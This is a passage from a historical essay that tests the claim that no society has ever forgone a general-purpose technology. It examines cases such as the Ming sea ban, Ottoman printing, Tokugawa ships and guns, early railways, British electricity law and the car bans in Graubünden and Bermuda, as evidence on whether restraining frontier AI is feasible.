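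Neither side of that dispute considered the electricity supply. Taalbi and Nielsen (2021), in *The role of energy infrastructure in shaping early adoption*, analysed more than 36,000 American car models and concluded that the slow growth of electricity grids had a key influence on manufacturers' choice of engine. In their simulations, grids that spread 15 or 20 years earlier would have tipped the balance towards electric cars, especially in cities. Bakker (2021), in *Infrastructure killed the electric car*, summarises the 20-year result as a possible market share of 68 to 79 per cent for electric cars. Mom, writing about trucks, thought the limited grid less important than small firms' reluctance to pay for a charging station.

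If the electric car declined because its batteries were inadequate, petrol replaced it as steam replaced sail, but if the cause was taste or the late arrival of electricity grids, a workable technology was delayed for most of a century. Electric vehicles now account for more than a quarter of car sales worldwide, according to *How to steer EVs towards the road of ‘mass adoption’* (Woolgar, Hackett and Speelman, 2025). The cause of this revival is also disputed. Eisler's *Age of Auto Electric* attributes it more to policy and economic conditions than to better batteries. If that is correct, it weakens the claim that batteries alone held the electric car back.

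Even the length of the delay depends on which start date the coder chooses. Fink and his co-authors date the electric car from a 1973 General Motors prototype and find an average adoption lag of 37 years, which is quite ordinary for their sample. If they had counted from 1900, the same adoption dates would have given a lag of about 110 years.

Under any of these explanations, however, nobody decided to do without electric cars. Buyers and manufacturers made separate choices, and they kept buying and making cars. The case can show that a technology's path depends on circumstances, which is useful against the view that every feasible invention is adopted as soon as it is possible, but it cannot show that a society is able to forgo a technology.

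Steam-powered road vehicles are a more promising candidate. Local governments banned them from city streets for fear of boiler explosions, and the historian Clay McShane, quoted in Longreads, argues that the steamers built before the 1890s failed mostly because of regulation. The car pioneer Hiram Percy Maxim thought builders could have made steam vehicles in 1870 or 1880 instead of waiting until 1895. If McShane is right, regulation held back a workable technology for 15 to 25 years. But an earlier historian, John Bell Rae, argued that steam was the wrong technology for the road. If so, it would have failed even without the bans.

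### Where to set the threshold

A defender of the no-precedent claim can require that a society gave up the technology completely, permanently, everywhere, on purpose and without a replacement. Hardly anything could meet that standard, because nobody can observe permanence, a single country that carries on disqualifies a worldwide ban, and a few surviving uses disqualify a complete one. The standard makes the claim nearly impossible to refute, but also mostly irrelevant to AI. A treaty that held back frontier AI for forty years would fail the same test, so the lack of a passing case is little evidence about whether such a treaty could work.

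A critic can make the opposite mistake by counting any official prohibition, however brief or local. By that standard, the claim is false, because Kelly's list already includes bans on electricity, cars and computers. But this refutation also shows little, because petrol cars came to dominate Germany even though Bremen and Hamburg prohibited petrol taxis.

Durable slowing falls between these. It is a deliberate restriction that holds adoption or progress well below its likely course for decades. A coder needs to find an identifiable decision, a restriction lasting at least twenty years or so, and a gap larger than the ordinary differences between comparable countries. The twenty-year threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and a shorter period might do for a technology as fast as the mobile internet, so it is sensible to report how the verdict changes at ten years and at fifty.

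How long a restriction must have lasted to count as a precedent should also depend on the forecast. If the question is whether governments could hold back frontier AI for twenty years, the relevant precedents are restrictions that lasted about twenty years, including those that later collapsed. Only much longer restrictions are relevant to whether humanity will never build it. It is inconsistent to accept only permanent abandonment as a precedent and then conclude from the historical record that even a temporary pause is hopeless.

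## Ocean ships, printing and firearms before 1800

The oldest candidates for a forgone general-purpose technology are ocean ships in Ming China, printing in the Ottoman Empire and firearms in Tokugawa Japan. Each state is reputed to have turned away from the technology while Europeans were using it to great effect. Catholic Europe is a useful comparison because its rulers also feared the printing press but kept it.

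### Ming China: the treasure fleets and the sea ban

Between 1405 and 1433, the admiral Zheng He led seven fleets from China into the Indian Ocean, and some of his ships reached East Africa. The first fleet carried about 27,000 people. A new emperor stopped the voyages in 1424. His successor sent one more fleet, and no later emperor sent another.

The court abandoned the fleets mainly to save money. The voyages brought prestige and exotic gifts but little revenue, the Mongols threatened the northern frontier, and many officials resented the palace eunuchs who ran the fleets. The state also had less need of seagoing ships because the reopened Grand Canal carried grain from south to north. Historians still dispute the size of the largest ships, since the official history gives a length of well over 100 metres, which many specialists think impossible for a wooden hull. The state did give up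 ships it had already used, but because the motive was cost, the case is weak evidence about whether a society can refuse something it finds valuable.

The ban on private sea trade is better evidence. In 1371, decades before Zheng He sailed, the dynasty's founder, the Hongwu emperor, forbade his subjects to trade overseas. He feared pirates and the remnants of his rivals along the coast, and he wanted foreign trade to pass only through official tribute missions. Later emperors reissued the ban many times. Some edicts also forbade private builders to make ships with more than two masts, which restricted the technology as well as the trade.

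Coastal garrisons enforced these rules, and smugglers risked execution. But local officials and landowning families often invested in the smuggling. Chinese, Japanese and Portuguese merchants met at island harbours such as Shuangyu, near Ningbo, which imperial forces destroyed in 1548. The crackdown drove many traders into piracy, and raiders devastated the coast during the 1550s. In 1567 the court partly gave way and licensed merchants to sail from a single port in Fujian, though trade with Japan remained illegal. Chinese junks were soon carrying silk to Manila in exchange for American silver.

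The ban therefore stood for 196 years, but historians disagree about how much it restrained. The repeated orders suggest that people were breaking it, and enforcement was slack for long periods. Trade grew after 1567, which suggests that the ban had held shipping down, although some of that growth was smuggling that had become legal and some came from the new supply of silver. China restricted who could use ocean ships and for what, but it never gave up ships altogether, since river and coastal vessels sailed throughout.

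### The Ottoman ban that may not have existed

Jewish refugees from Spain were printing in Istanbul by 1493, within about half a century of Gutenberg's invention. Armenians opened a press there in 1567 and Greeks in 1627. Yet nobody in the Ottoman Empire printed a book in Ottoman Turkish, which was written in Arabic script, until İbrahim Müteferrika published a dictionary in 1729. The usual explanation is that Sultan Bayezid II banned such printing in 1485 and that his son Selim I renewed the ban in 1515, on pain of death.

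The historian Kathryn Schwartz looked for those decrees and could not find them. Blair (2023), her former teacher, recounts that Schwartz traced the footnotes to a French book of 1584 by André Thevet, an unreliable traveller who knew no Arabic and offered no evidence. Thevet also gave the first date as 1483, and he wrote that the sultan had forbidden people to use printed books, rather than to print them. Two later decrees survive, and neither is a ban. In 1588 Murad III ordered officials to protect two European merchants who were importing printed books in Arabic, Persian and Turkish, and in 1727 Ahmed III licensed Müteferrika's press. Count Marsigli, an Italian who had lived among Ottoman soldiers as a prisoner and spoke their language, flatly denied that a ban existed. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?* (2023), Schwartz argues that the story arose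 because early modern European scholars wanted to explain a supposed Ottoman inadequacy.

The missing decrees do not settle whether printing was banned, because the Ottoman archives hold no edicts at all from before 1553. The economists Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin (2010) make this point in *The Political Economy of Mass Printing*. They doubt the famous edict but think that some severe restriction was in force, citing the licence of 1727, which promised that the new technique would be "unveiled like a bride" and not hidden again. Pearse (2009), in *Printing banned by Islam?*, concludes from the same documents that there was a ban in practice, whatever its legal form.

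The best support for a restriction comes from travellers. *The Müteferrika Press* (Sabev 2025) cites a French naturalist who visited Istanbul in the 1540s and reported that Jewish printers could not use Arabic type. In a 1634 letter, a Jewish book collector explained that he would have to print the Arabic part of a planned book in Hebrew letters because "the Turks do not want it" in Arabic ones. Since these reports concern printers from religious minorities, they are fair evidence of a rule about which scripts non-Muslims could print, but much weaker evidence that a sultan ever forbade Muslims to print.

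### Why a ruler might refuse a useful technology

Coşgel and his co-authors offer a model of why a sultan would have wanted a ban. A ruler lives on a share of what his subjects produce. A new technology increases production, but it may also reduce his share if it weakens the people who persuade taxpayers that he is entitled to rule. Let θ measure how much use he permits, from 1 for a complete ban up to θ\* for free use. The three economists write his net revenue as

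*R* = β₀*S*₀θe^(γθ)

where *S*₀ is output under the old technology, β₀ sets the ruler's share of it, and γ is negative if the technology undermines his legitimacy. Revenue rises with θ only while 1 + γθ is positive. If γ is above −1/θ\*, he gains most from free use. If γ lies between −1 and −1/θ\*, he should permit use only up to θ = −1/γ. If γ is below −1, he does best to ban the technology completely.

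Suppose that free use would quadruple output, so θ\* = 4, and that γ = −0.5. Compared with a ban, a ruler collects about 21 per cent more if he permits use up to θ = 2, but about 11 per cent less if he permits free use, even though his subjects would then be four times as productive.

The economists argue that Ottoman religious scholars, who taught by word of mouth, supplied much of the sultan's legitimacy, and that cheap books would have broken their hold on knowledge. Guns, by contrast, benefited the sultan by strengthening the soldiers who helped collect taxes. The Ottomans began to use firearms within a few decades of encountering them, and by the mid-sixteenth century most of the Janissaries, the sultan's standing infantry, carried them. By the 1720s a few families dominated the religious hierarchy, its reputation had fallen, and provincial notables had become a rival source of support,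 so a licensed press was less dangerous to the sultan.

The contrast with guns is the strongest part of this account, because it rules out a general Ottoman dislike of foreign inventions. But nobody has measured γ, and the economists infer its value largely from what the sultans did. The model also assumes that a sultan made a decision, and Schwartz objects that nobody has shown that any did. Still, the model exposes a gap in the no-precedent claim. The choice depends on whether a technology would benefit the people who decide, but the claim's defenders tend to assume that any technology that would enrich the country is too valuable to give up.

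### Weak demand as a rival explanation

The rival explanation is that few Ottoman readers wanted printed books. An Istanbul bookseller told the French scholar Antoine Galland in the 1670s that he could not sell a printed copy of Avicenna's medical textbook, although handwritten copies cost far more. A press in Rome had printed that edition in 1593, and Sabev reports that 810 unsold copies were still in storage in a Florentine palace in the eighteenth century. Western editions were often full of errors, though, so readers who rejected them might still have bought good local ones.

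Müteferrika's own sales are stronger evidence that demand was weak. Istanbul Tarihi's *The Printing Presses of Istanbul (1453-1839)* reports that he printed 17 works in 12,500 copies, and attributes the closure of the press soon after his death to low sales. Only 33 books came out in the whole century. Ayalon, in *The Arabic Print Revolution*, dates the real start of printing in Turkish and Arabic in the empire to the nineteenth century. If a ban had been holding back strong demand, output should have jumped after 1727.

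Continuing restrictions explain some of the slow start. The licence allowed Müteferrika and one partner to print books on subjects such as history, medicine and astronomy, but not the Qur'an or books on religious law, which Müteferrika had also left out of his petition. Three judges and the head of a dervish lodge supervised the proofreading. Başaran (2023), in *Reconsidering the Role of Ulema and Scribal Actors in the Ottoman Transition*, adds that religious scholars ran the press after Müteferrika's death, which is hard to reconcile with the older view of a clergy united against printing. The government lifted the exclusion of religious subjects in 1802, and the first officially approved printed Qur'an appeared in 1874. In 1831 the state set up a press for its first official newspaper, and over the following decade six new presses opened and published 278 books.

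Two comparisons help explain why printing for Ottoman Muslims began late. Jewish printers in Istanbul published about 800 titles before the nineteenth century, so the city had the skills and materials, although these printers could also sell to Jewish readers abroad. In Iran, a neighbouring Muslim state outside Ottoman rule, printing for Muslims in Arabic type began only in 1817 or 1818. Iran's delay was at least as long, which suggests that causes common to both states, such as the prestige of handwriting or the small number of readers, mattered more than a decree from Istanbul.

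*Did the Ottomans Print Arabic-Script Texts Before the 18th Century?* (2025) complicates the chronology further by describing tax receipts in Arabic script printed from wooden blocks in the 1690s, either for the government or by forgers. Still, Turkish readers went without locally printed books for nearly three centuries. Suleyman and Bhaskar list the Ottoman press as an example of failed containment, which is a strange choice. If the sultans did ban printing, the ban was one of the most durable on record, and otherwise there was no containment that could have failed.

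### Catholic Europe: censoring books and keeping the press

European opponents of printing made similar complaints. In the early 1470s Filippo de Strata, a monk and scribe near Venice, urged the city's ruler to act against printers, whom he accused of corrupting the young and ruining copyists. Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* recounts that the ruler ignored him. Coşgel and colleagues report that the scribes' guild in Paris delayed the press by 20 years. But more than 110 presses were at work in western Europe by 1480.

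The Church used printing presses early on to produce indulgences and propaganda against the Turks. It became seriously worried about printing when Protestants used it too. Rulers licensed printers, inspectors read manuscripts before publication, and in 1559 the papacy issued its Index of prohibited books. French authorities executed some publishers of Protestant works. In January 1535, after Protestants had put up placards attacking the Mass, Francis I banned all printing in France on pain of hanging, but he suspended the order within weeks.

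None of this stopped Protestant printing. Preachers read pamphlets aloud to people who could not read, artists attacked the pope in cheap woodcuts, and a printer in trouble with one ruler could move to another's territory. Censorship did shape what people published, and subversive writers often kept to handwritten copies long after printing had spread. The Index lasted until 1966. But Catholic governments were trying to control particular books while keeping the benefits of the press, so the case belongs under "restricted in some uses". It shows how hard it is to police a technology's content after allowing the technology to spread, but it has little bearing on whether a state could have refused the press altogether.

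### Tokugawa Japan and the gun

Firearms are not on any of the standard lists, so their history in Japan cannot refute the no-precedent claim. The case is still worth examining because Japan reputedly gave up firearms for more than two centuries, and because it was unusually isolated from military rivals.

The story comes from *Giving Up the Gun*, a 1979 book by Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College. Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in 1543, and Japanese smiths soon improved them. By 1575 guns were deciding battles. In Perrin's account, as Kirkus Reviews (1979) summarised it, the Japanese abandoned guns after 1637 and did without them until Commodore Perry's American squadron arrived in the 1850s. Perrin took this as proof that a society can reverse technological change. He also claimed that the episode proved an economy can be prosperous without growing, but the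 historian Watt (1979) could not see how, even in a friendly early review, *a giant step back*.

Japanese historians reject the claim that Japan gave up guns, and *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto 2018) collects their findings. Toyotomi Hideyoshi's "sword hunt" of 1588 ordered peasants to surrender all weapons, including guns, but officials mainly enforced it against the public wearing of swords, which marked a warrior's rank. Villagers kept guns to hunt and to protect crops from boar and deer. In the main parts of the Kumamoto domain, they had 1,630 guns in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, peasants had more than 1,000 guns, while the lord's warriors had only 200. The 955 households of one mountain district had 436 guns in 1745 and 586 in 1836.

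Licences and custom governed these weapons. Domains kept registers of guns, and villages decided who could be trusted with one; one village refused to renew a man's permission because it thought him selfish. In a 1610 order, the government threatened to annihilate any village that used weapons in a quarrel over land or water. Lords and peasants also reached an informal understanding not to fire on each other, and in most uprisings peasants used guns only to give signals. The main exception was the revolt of 1637–38, after which the local lord confiscated 324 guns from the surviving rebels. His successor returned them in 1639.

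Military gunmaking did shrink and stagnate, however, while hunting guns stayed common. *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, by the newsletter writer lupusyonderboy, reports that the government's standing order in 1673 was for 53 large matchlocks one year and 334 small ones the next. For most of the eighteenth century it was only 35 and 250. The article also repeats Perrin's report that a shogun showed no interest in a gift of flintlock pistols from Dutch traders. The most likely reason for the decline is peace. After 1638 the shoguns had no major war to fight at home and no foreign enemy close enough to take advantage if they fell behind, so they gave up little that they needed.

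Tokugawa Japan's ships are a better case than its guns because there was an explicit prohibition, the motive is known, and the technology is on at least the longer list. In 1613 Japanese shipwrights built a European-style galleon that crossed the Pacific. In 1635 the shogunate forbade its subjects to sail abroad, on pain of death, and limited the size of ships. It wanted to keep out Christianity and to prevent regional lords from growing rich and strong through foreign trade. Coastal shipping flourished, but Japanese merchants stayed off the oceans until after Perry's arrival. The government lifted the limit on large ships in 1853 and the ban on foreign travel in 1866.

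### Held back for a century, in one state

| Case | Dates | Outcome | Durable slowing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese treasure voyages | Ended 1433 | Abandoned after use | Doubtful, since the motive was mainly cost |
| Ming ban on private sea trade | 1371–1567 | Banned in one place; restricted in some uses | Yes, despite heavy smuggling |
| Printing in Ottoman Turkish | About 1450–1729 | Delayed | Unproven, because the cause is uncertain |
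| Ottoman printing of religious books | 1727–1802 | Restricted in some uses | Probably, for that use only |
| Catholic censorship | Index, 1559–1966 | Restricted in some uses | No |
| Tokugawa firearms | 1630s–1850s | Restricted in some uses | No general-purpose technology; military use declined |
| Tokugawa ban on overseas voyages | 1635–1866 | Banned in one place; restricted in some uses | Yes |

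The longer list of general-purpose technologies gives two cases of deliberate restraint, since governments in China and Japan held back ocean shipping for more than a century. The Chinese case counts only if the list's entry for the three-masted ship is read generously, and coastal shipping continued in both countries. Ottoman printing would be a third case, and the most impressive, if anyone could show that a ruler had decided to hold it back. None of these cases counts on the short list, which has only steam, electricity and information technology.

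None of the restrictions was worldwide. Portuguese ships reached the Chinese coast while the Ming ban was in force, Dutch ships called at Nagasaki throughout the Japanese one, and printers in Rome sold books in Arabic type more than a century before Müteferrika opened his press.

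## Steam, railways, electricity and cars from 1780 to 1950

People who claim that no general-purpose technology has ever been given up mention steam and electricity far more often than ships or printing. Governments restricted steam, electricity, railways and cars, but they usually limited one design, one use or one direction of trade. Cars were the only one of the four that some places tried to ban completely.

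### James Watt and high-pressure steam

James Watt's engines used steam at roughly atmospheric pressure. The steam filled a cylinder and then condensed in a separate vessel, leaving a vacuum that provided most of the power. A high-pressure engine drives the piston with much hotter steam and can then release it into the air, so it needs no condenser. Locomotives depended on the high-pressure engine's smaller size and lower weight. Technics History's *High-Pressure, Part I* (2022) compares two 24-horsepower engines. The high-pressure one weighed half a ton, while the Watt type weighed four times as much and had a cylinder three times as wide.

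Watt described a high-pressure engine in a letter of 1769 but never built one, and he argued against the idea until he died in 1819. Parliament extended his 1769 patent on the separate condenser to 1800. Richard Trevithick in Cornwall and Oliver Evans in Philadelphia both had high-pressure engines by about 1802. Boldrin and Levine (2008), in *James Watt*, conclude from this timing that the patent delayed the high-pressure engine by about 16 years. They add that Watt's firm stopped its employee William Murdoch from developing a high-pressure steam carriage in the 1780s.

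They also calculate that Britain added about 750 horsepower of steam engines a year under the patent and more than 4,000 a year in the three decades after it. The contrast is weaker in percentage terms. Their estimates imply that total horsepower rose from about 5,000 in 1760 to 35,000 in 1800 and 165,000 in 1830, which is growth of about 5 per cent a year before 1800 and only slightly more afterwards. Fuel efficiency supports their argument better, since it changed little under the patent and then rose about fivefold between 1810 and 1835.

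Selgin and Turner (2011), in *Strong Steam, Weak Patents, or the Myth of Watt’s Innovation-Blocking Monopoly, Exploded*, blame other causes for the delay, including a widespread belief that high-pressure engines were too dangerous. They think Watt's patent may even have helped, because Trevithick turned to high pressure to avoid it. According to Organizations and Markets' *Intellectual Steam* (2010), they also point out that English law did not allow patents on general ideas, so Watt's rights covered the condenser, not steam power itself. Bottomley (2021), in *Did James Watt's patent(s) really delay the industrial revolution?*, used new archival material to argue that Watt and his partner were reluctant to sue and ultimately willing to license.

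Two comparisons favour the sceptics. Watt's patent had no force in the United States, yet Evans, who was already interested in steam in the 1780s, had no working high-pressure engine until about 1802. Nuvolari and Verspagen (2009) report in *Technical choice, innovation, and British steam engineering, 1800–50* that Lancashire's mill owners still preferred Watt's low-pressure engines after the British patent ended, although the fuel savings of the Cornish high-pressure engines were common knowledge.

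The difficulty of making safe boilers probably mattered more than legal obstacles. A safe boiler needed large wrought-iron plates and rivets that fitted their holes, which ironmasters and toolmakers learned to supply only in the decades around 1800. In any case, the dispute concerns only one branch of steam power, and Britain kept building steam engines throughout.

### Machine-breakers and export bans

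The Luddites were textile workers who destroyed machines that threatened their trades. The attacks began with knitting frames in Nottinghamshire in 1811 and spread to Yorkshire and Lancashire in 1812. In Yorkshire the leaders were croppers, skilled men who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth. A Tudor statute had protected them by banning the gig mill, a machine for raising the nap of cloth, but Parliament suspended the statute in 1803 and repealed it in 1809.

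The state defended the machines with soldiers and made machine-breaking a capital crime. The National Archives' *The proclamation of Ned Ludd* records that 17 men were hanged at York in January 1813. Transformer puts the number of soldiers at around 12,000 and of active Luddites in the low thousands, in an industry that employed up to a million people. The movement shows that a small group of people who lost out from a technology could not stop it against the government's will, but it has little bearing on what happens when the government itself wants to stop one.

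Farm labourers had more success in the Swing riots of 1830, when they wrecked hundreds of threshing machines across southern England. The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded that many farmers were slow to bring the machines back. But labour was cheap in those counties, so farmers lost little by doing without them.

Parliament's own restrictions were meant to keep technology from foreigners. An act of 1696 banned the export of stocking frames, and a law of 1719 penalised anyone who enticed skilled workers abroad. Between 1774 and 1786, further acts extended the export ban to most textile machinery and to equipment for making metal goods, paper, glass and pottery. In *Damming the Flood*, Jeremy (1977) found from the Board of Trade's records that officials were very ingenious in administering the policy, but that it became steadily harder to enforce.

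Britain's technology first leaked abroad through its workers. Samuel Slater, who had managed a cotton mill in Derbyshire, sailed for America in 1789 and had spinning machines running in Rhode Island by the end of 1790. William Cockerill took his knowledge of wool machinery to what is now Belgium, where his family became leading machine-makers. Jeremy quotes Samuel Mearbeck, a cutler who reached Boston with his tools. Customs officers there asked whether he had sworn a false oath to get out of England, and they laughed and wrote down his answer, a line of verse meaning that an oath belongs to the man who imposes it.

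Parliament allowed artisans to emigrate in 1824 but kept the ban on exporting machinery, while officials licensed a growing number of exceptions. By 1843 ministers had given up on the remaining restrictions. Hansard's *House Of Commons* for 10 August records William Gladstone, speaking for the government, calling the law "nugatory". Exporters sent machines out in pieces. If customs officers seized some of the parts, the owners could buy them back for a nominal sum, because they were worthless to anyone else, and then ship them. The list of prohibited goods also covered old designs and left out new ones. In the Lords, Hansard's *HL Deb 21 August 1843 vol 71 cc974-82* records the Earl of Dalhousie recalling a witness who said he could export Edinburgh Castle by such means. Earl Stanhope replied that the ban could work if machine-makers had to report their customers to the authorities. Parliament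 repealed the ban without trying his scheme.

The speeches also give a rough measure of the ban's effect. Gladstone said that foreign manufacturers had paid about 50 per cent more than British ones for their machines when they depended on smugglers, and 20 to 30 per cent more once Belgium made its own. Machinery made up at most 5 per cent of the value of the finished goods. On these figures, even the smugglers' premium added only about 2.5 per cent to the cost of foreign cloth. Ministers who wanted repeal had a reason to understate the ban's effect, but so small an added cost would hardly have kept a country from industrialising.

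As Dalhousie mentioned, anyone could legally export a steam engine, so the ban that Barnett and colleagues cite never covered the general-purpose technology itself.

### Railways in Austria, Russia and China

Two emperors are reputed to have refused railways because they feared revolution. *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson 2002; journal article 2006) is the best-known analysis. Its model resembles the one for the Ottoman press, but it depends on the ruler's chance of staying in power.

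Suppose that a new technology multiplies output by α. A ruler who permits it keeps power with probability ½ + μ, where μ is his advantage over any challenger. Blocking it preserves the old order and raises his advantage to γμ, with γ above 1, but his subjects resent the lost income, so the probability becomes ½ + γμ − (α − 1). If α is 1.1 and γ is 2, a weak ruler with μ = 0.05 has a 55 per cent chance of keeping power if he permits the technology and 50 per cent if he blocks it. At μ = 0.3, his chance is 80 per cent if he permits it and 100 per cent if he blocks it. At μ = 0.5 he is safe either way, so he gains by permitting it and collecting the extra taxes. Rulers of moderate strength are therefore the most likely to block, especially if power brings them large private benefits.

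Acemoglu and Robinson place Francis I of Austria and Nicholas I of Russia in that dangerous middle. Francis refused a plan for a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country", and they say Austria's first line came after he died in 1835. They write that Nicholas allowed only one line in Russia between 1825 and 1855, and that the state changed its policy after losing the Crimean War.

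Both accounts overstate the resistance. Francis delayed steam railways by a few years at most. His government approved a horse-drawn railway from Budweis to Linz in 1824, and its first section was in service by 1827. The first Austrian steam line began running in 1837, two years after the first in Belgium and Germany and in the same year as the line from Paris to Saint-Germain. In 1841, with Metternich still in office, the government decided to build the main lines itself.

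Under Nicholas I, a short railway from St Petersburg to Tsarskoye Selo opened in 1837. In 1842 he ordered a line of about 650 kilometres from St Petersburg to Moscow, against the advice of senior ministers, and it opened in 1851. Russia still had only roughly 1,000 kilometres of track in 1855, less than a tenth of Britain's total. Some of that gap may well have been deliberate, since officials worried that trains would spread unrest, but Russia was also poor, vast and short of capital.

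Acemoglu and Robinson concede that their interpretation of these histories is speculative. Arslanov (2016) criticises their wider work on institutions and growth and finds a systematic bias in how they read their cases.

China's case looks clearer at first, because its government bought a working railway and tore it up. *Laying the rails for fast development of railroads* (Li, 2025) recounts that a British merchant laid 600 metres of track outside a Beijing gate in 1865 to demonstrate the technology, and that the court soon had it removed. In 1876 the British firm Jardine, Matheson & Co. opened a line of about nine miles between Shanghai and Woosung without the government's permission. A train killed a man that August. After negotiations with British diplomats, the Chinese authorities bought the railway for 285,000 taels of silver, and it closed in October 1877. The governor-general, Shen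 Baozhen, sent the rails to Taiwan, where they rusted.

Bodies and Structures 2.0's *China's First Railroads* attributes the decision largely to worries about the political and economic effects of railways, and to the throne never having properly consented to this one. *Merchants, Mandarins, and the Railway* (2015) describes Shen as a reformer who meant to rebuild the line in Taiwan, and blames the government's inability to raise money for large projects. The two explanations are compatible if officials objected to a foreign railway and could not pay for a Chinese one.

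A Chinese mining company opened a six-mile coal railway at Tangshan in 1881, only four years after the Woosung line closed. But China still had just a few hundred kilometres of track when it lost its war with Japan in 1895. A new line from Shanghai to Woosung opened in 1898. India had opened its first passenger railway in 1853 and Japan in 1872, so China was slow by Asian as well as European standards. It remains uncertain how much of the delay was due to policy and how much to lack of money.

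### Electricity and the British law of 1882

Nobody in power proposed to do without electricity. The British law that critics blame for holding it back was meant to stop private companies from gaining permanent local monopolies like those the gas companies had.

The Electric Lighting Act of 1882 set out how a company could get the right to dig up streets and lay cables. After 21 years, the local authority could force the company to sell at the current value of its plant, with nothing for goodwill or future profits. Parliament had set the same 21-year period for tramways in 1870.

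Such a clause shortens the time in which investors can recover their money. In the worst case, the plant is worth nothing at the end. If investors want 5 per cent a year, the company must then earn about 7.8 per cent of its capital annually over 21 years, but only about 5.7 per cent over 42 years. The clause also discourages expansion, because a cable laid in the fifteenth year has only six years left to pay for itself. In 1888 Parliament extended the period to 42 years.

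Companies and towns obtained dozens of permissions under the first Act and let most of them lapse. After 1888 investment revived, and serious construction soon began in London. In a 1962 article, the historian Thomas Hughes blamed the law for much of the British electrical industry's lag. In a 1979 history of the industry, the economist Ian Byatt put more weight on cheap gas and on how crude and expensive electric lighting still was.

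The timing fits both views. The Act's 21-year clause, its harshest, ended in 1888, just as alternating current was making it practical to supply a wide area from one station. A speculative boom in electrical shares had also begun to collapse before the Act became law, which gave investors another reason to stay away. Nor did the Act bind everyone. Factories and country houses could generate their own power, and from 1885 a station at the Grosvenor Gallery in London supplied customers over the rooftops, so it did not have to dig up the streets. The 21-year clause can therefore account for at most six years of delay, and probably less.

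Britain's longer lag had more to do with fragmentation. Small local suppliers used incompatible systems, and by Hughes's count Greater London had 65 electricity undertakings and ten frequencies before the First World War. Clarke and Cooke, who stress that they are not historians, note in *The ‘Old AI’* (2022) that American power was cheaper because it came from larger stations, which need a grid to connect them. Parliament sped up electrification by creating a public board in 1926 to build a grid, and Clarke and Cooke report that Britain had caught up with the best American practice nine years later.

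New York imposed the more dramatic restriction. After a lineman died in a tangle of wires above a lunchtime crowd, the city forced companies to put high-voltage lines underground. Clarke and Cooke report that most of the city's electricity supply was off for a short time in 1889 and 1890, and that candles and gas lit most of the New Year celebrations. The city went without electric light for months so that it would be safer afterwards. Thomas Edison, whose company sold direct current, wanted a complete ban on his competitors' alternating current. He failed, and the company that succeeded his was soon selling alternating-current equipment.

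### Engines on British roads

Steam carriages carried paying passengers in England in the early 1830s, including on a service between Gloucester and Cheltenham in 1831. Road trusts charged them heavy tolls. A parliamentary committee found the carriages safe and recommended toll relief, but the tolls stayed, and railways soon took most of the long-distance traffic.

The Locomotive Act of 1865 went further, limiting self-propelled vehicles to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns. It also required a crew of three, one of whom had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag. An amendment in 1878 dropped the national requirement for the flag, but someone still had to walk 20 yards ahead. Farmers and hauliers could tolerate these rules because a traction engine pulling a threshing machine was slow anyway, but a passenger vehicle was pointless if it could go no faster than walking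 pace.

In November 1896 a new law removed the requirement for a walking attendant for vehicles under three tons and allowed speeds of up to 14 miles an hour, which regulators reduced to 12. By then French firms had been selling petrol cars for about five years. Britain's first car factory, Daimler's in Coventry, also started work in 1896. A fair estimate is that the restrictions delayed petrol cars in Britain by about five years. Britain caught up quickly and had more than 100,000 private cars on its roads by 1914. Steam vehicles may have been set back further, since they were restricted for 31 years, but that depends on whether a good steam car was possible in the 1870s, which historians dispute.

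### Three places that banned cars

The Swiss canton of Graubünden banned cars from all its roads in August 1900. Residents complained of dust, noise and frightened animals, and the canton had invested heavily in a narrow-gauge railway. Drivers who reached the border had to hire horses to pull their cars across. The authorities later made exceptions for some official and commercial vehicles, including postal buses, but voters repeatedly refused to open the roads to private cars. Hoteliers feared that motoring tourists would go elsewhere. A narrow majority lifted the ban at the tenth vote, in June 1925.

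Few Swiss farmers could have afforded a car in 1905, so the ban did not deprive Graubünden of a full 25 years of motoring. It came close to doing so for visitors, businesses and richer residents, since cars were by then an ordinary sight in other cantons. Unusually, the public made the decision and repeatedly confirmed it, knowing from its neighbours exactly what it was refusing.

Prince Edward Island, a farming province of Canada, banned cars from its public roads in 1908, when it had only a handful of them. Farmers feared for their horses, especially on market days. The legislature relented as car ownership became realistic. It allowed cars on some roads three days a week in 1913 and removed the remaining limits on days by about 1919.

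Bermuda's ban lasted longest of the three. Its legislature prohibited private cars in 1908, after a petition from winter visitors who valued the quiet. Woodrow Wilson, the future American president, drafted the petition, and Mark Twain signed it. People travelled by carriage, bicycle and boat, and from 1931 also by rail. During the Second World War, British and American forces brought in motor vehicles, the railway wore out from heavy use, and residents saw what cars could do. The legislature allowed private cars in 1946, but limited their size and restricted each household to one. Both limits still apply.

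Bermuda, a society of some tens of thousands of people, kept private cars out for 38 years while the United States, its main source of visitors, became the most motorised country in the world. This counts as durable slowing, although a car is less useful on an island about 20 miles long than on a continent. Mackinac Island in Michigan, which is even smaller, has banned cars since 1898, apart from emergency vehicles and a few other exceptions.

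### Dates, endings and delays

The longer list of general-purpose technologies includes the car, so Bermuda and Graubünden are local exceptions to the no-precedent claim on that list. Both meet a twenty-year threshold but not a fifty-year one. On the short list, the claim holds for this period because no government covered here tried to keep its own people from using steam or electricity in general. The delays below are rough estimates from the comparisons already given, and most are upper limits.

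| Place and restriction | Years | Reason for ending | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain: Watt's patent and high-pressure engines | 1769–1800 | The patent expired | None to 16 years, disputed |
| Britain: emigration of artisans | 1719–1824 | Workers left anyway | Unknown, probably short |
| Britain: export of machinery | 1696–1843 | Smuggling and foreign machine-makers | Unknown, probably short |
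| Austria: steam railways | To 1835 | Francis I died | A few years at most |
| Russia: railways | 1825–1855 | Defeat in the Crimean War | Little for the first line; uncertain for the network |
| China: Woosung railway | 1877–1898 | The state built a new line | 21 years on that route |
| Britain: 21-year purchase clause for electricity | 1882–1888 | Parliament extended the period to 42 years | Six years at most |
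| New York: overhead electric wires | 1889–1890 | Companies moved the wires underground | Months |
| Britain: engines on roads | 1865–1896 | Parliament exempted light vehicles | About five years for petrol cars; uncertain for steam |
| Graubünden: cars | 1900–1925 | A popular vote, with tourism at stake | Up to 25 years |
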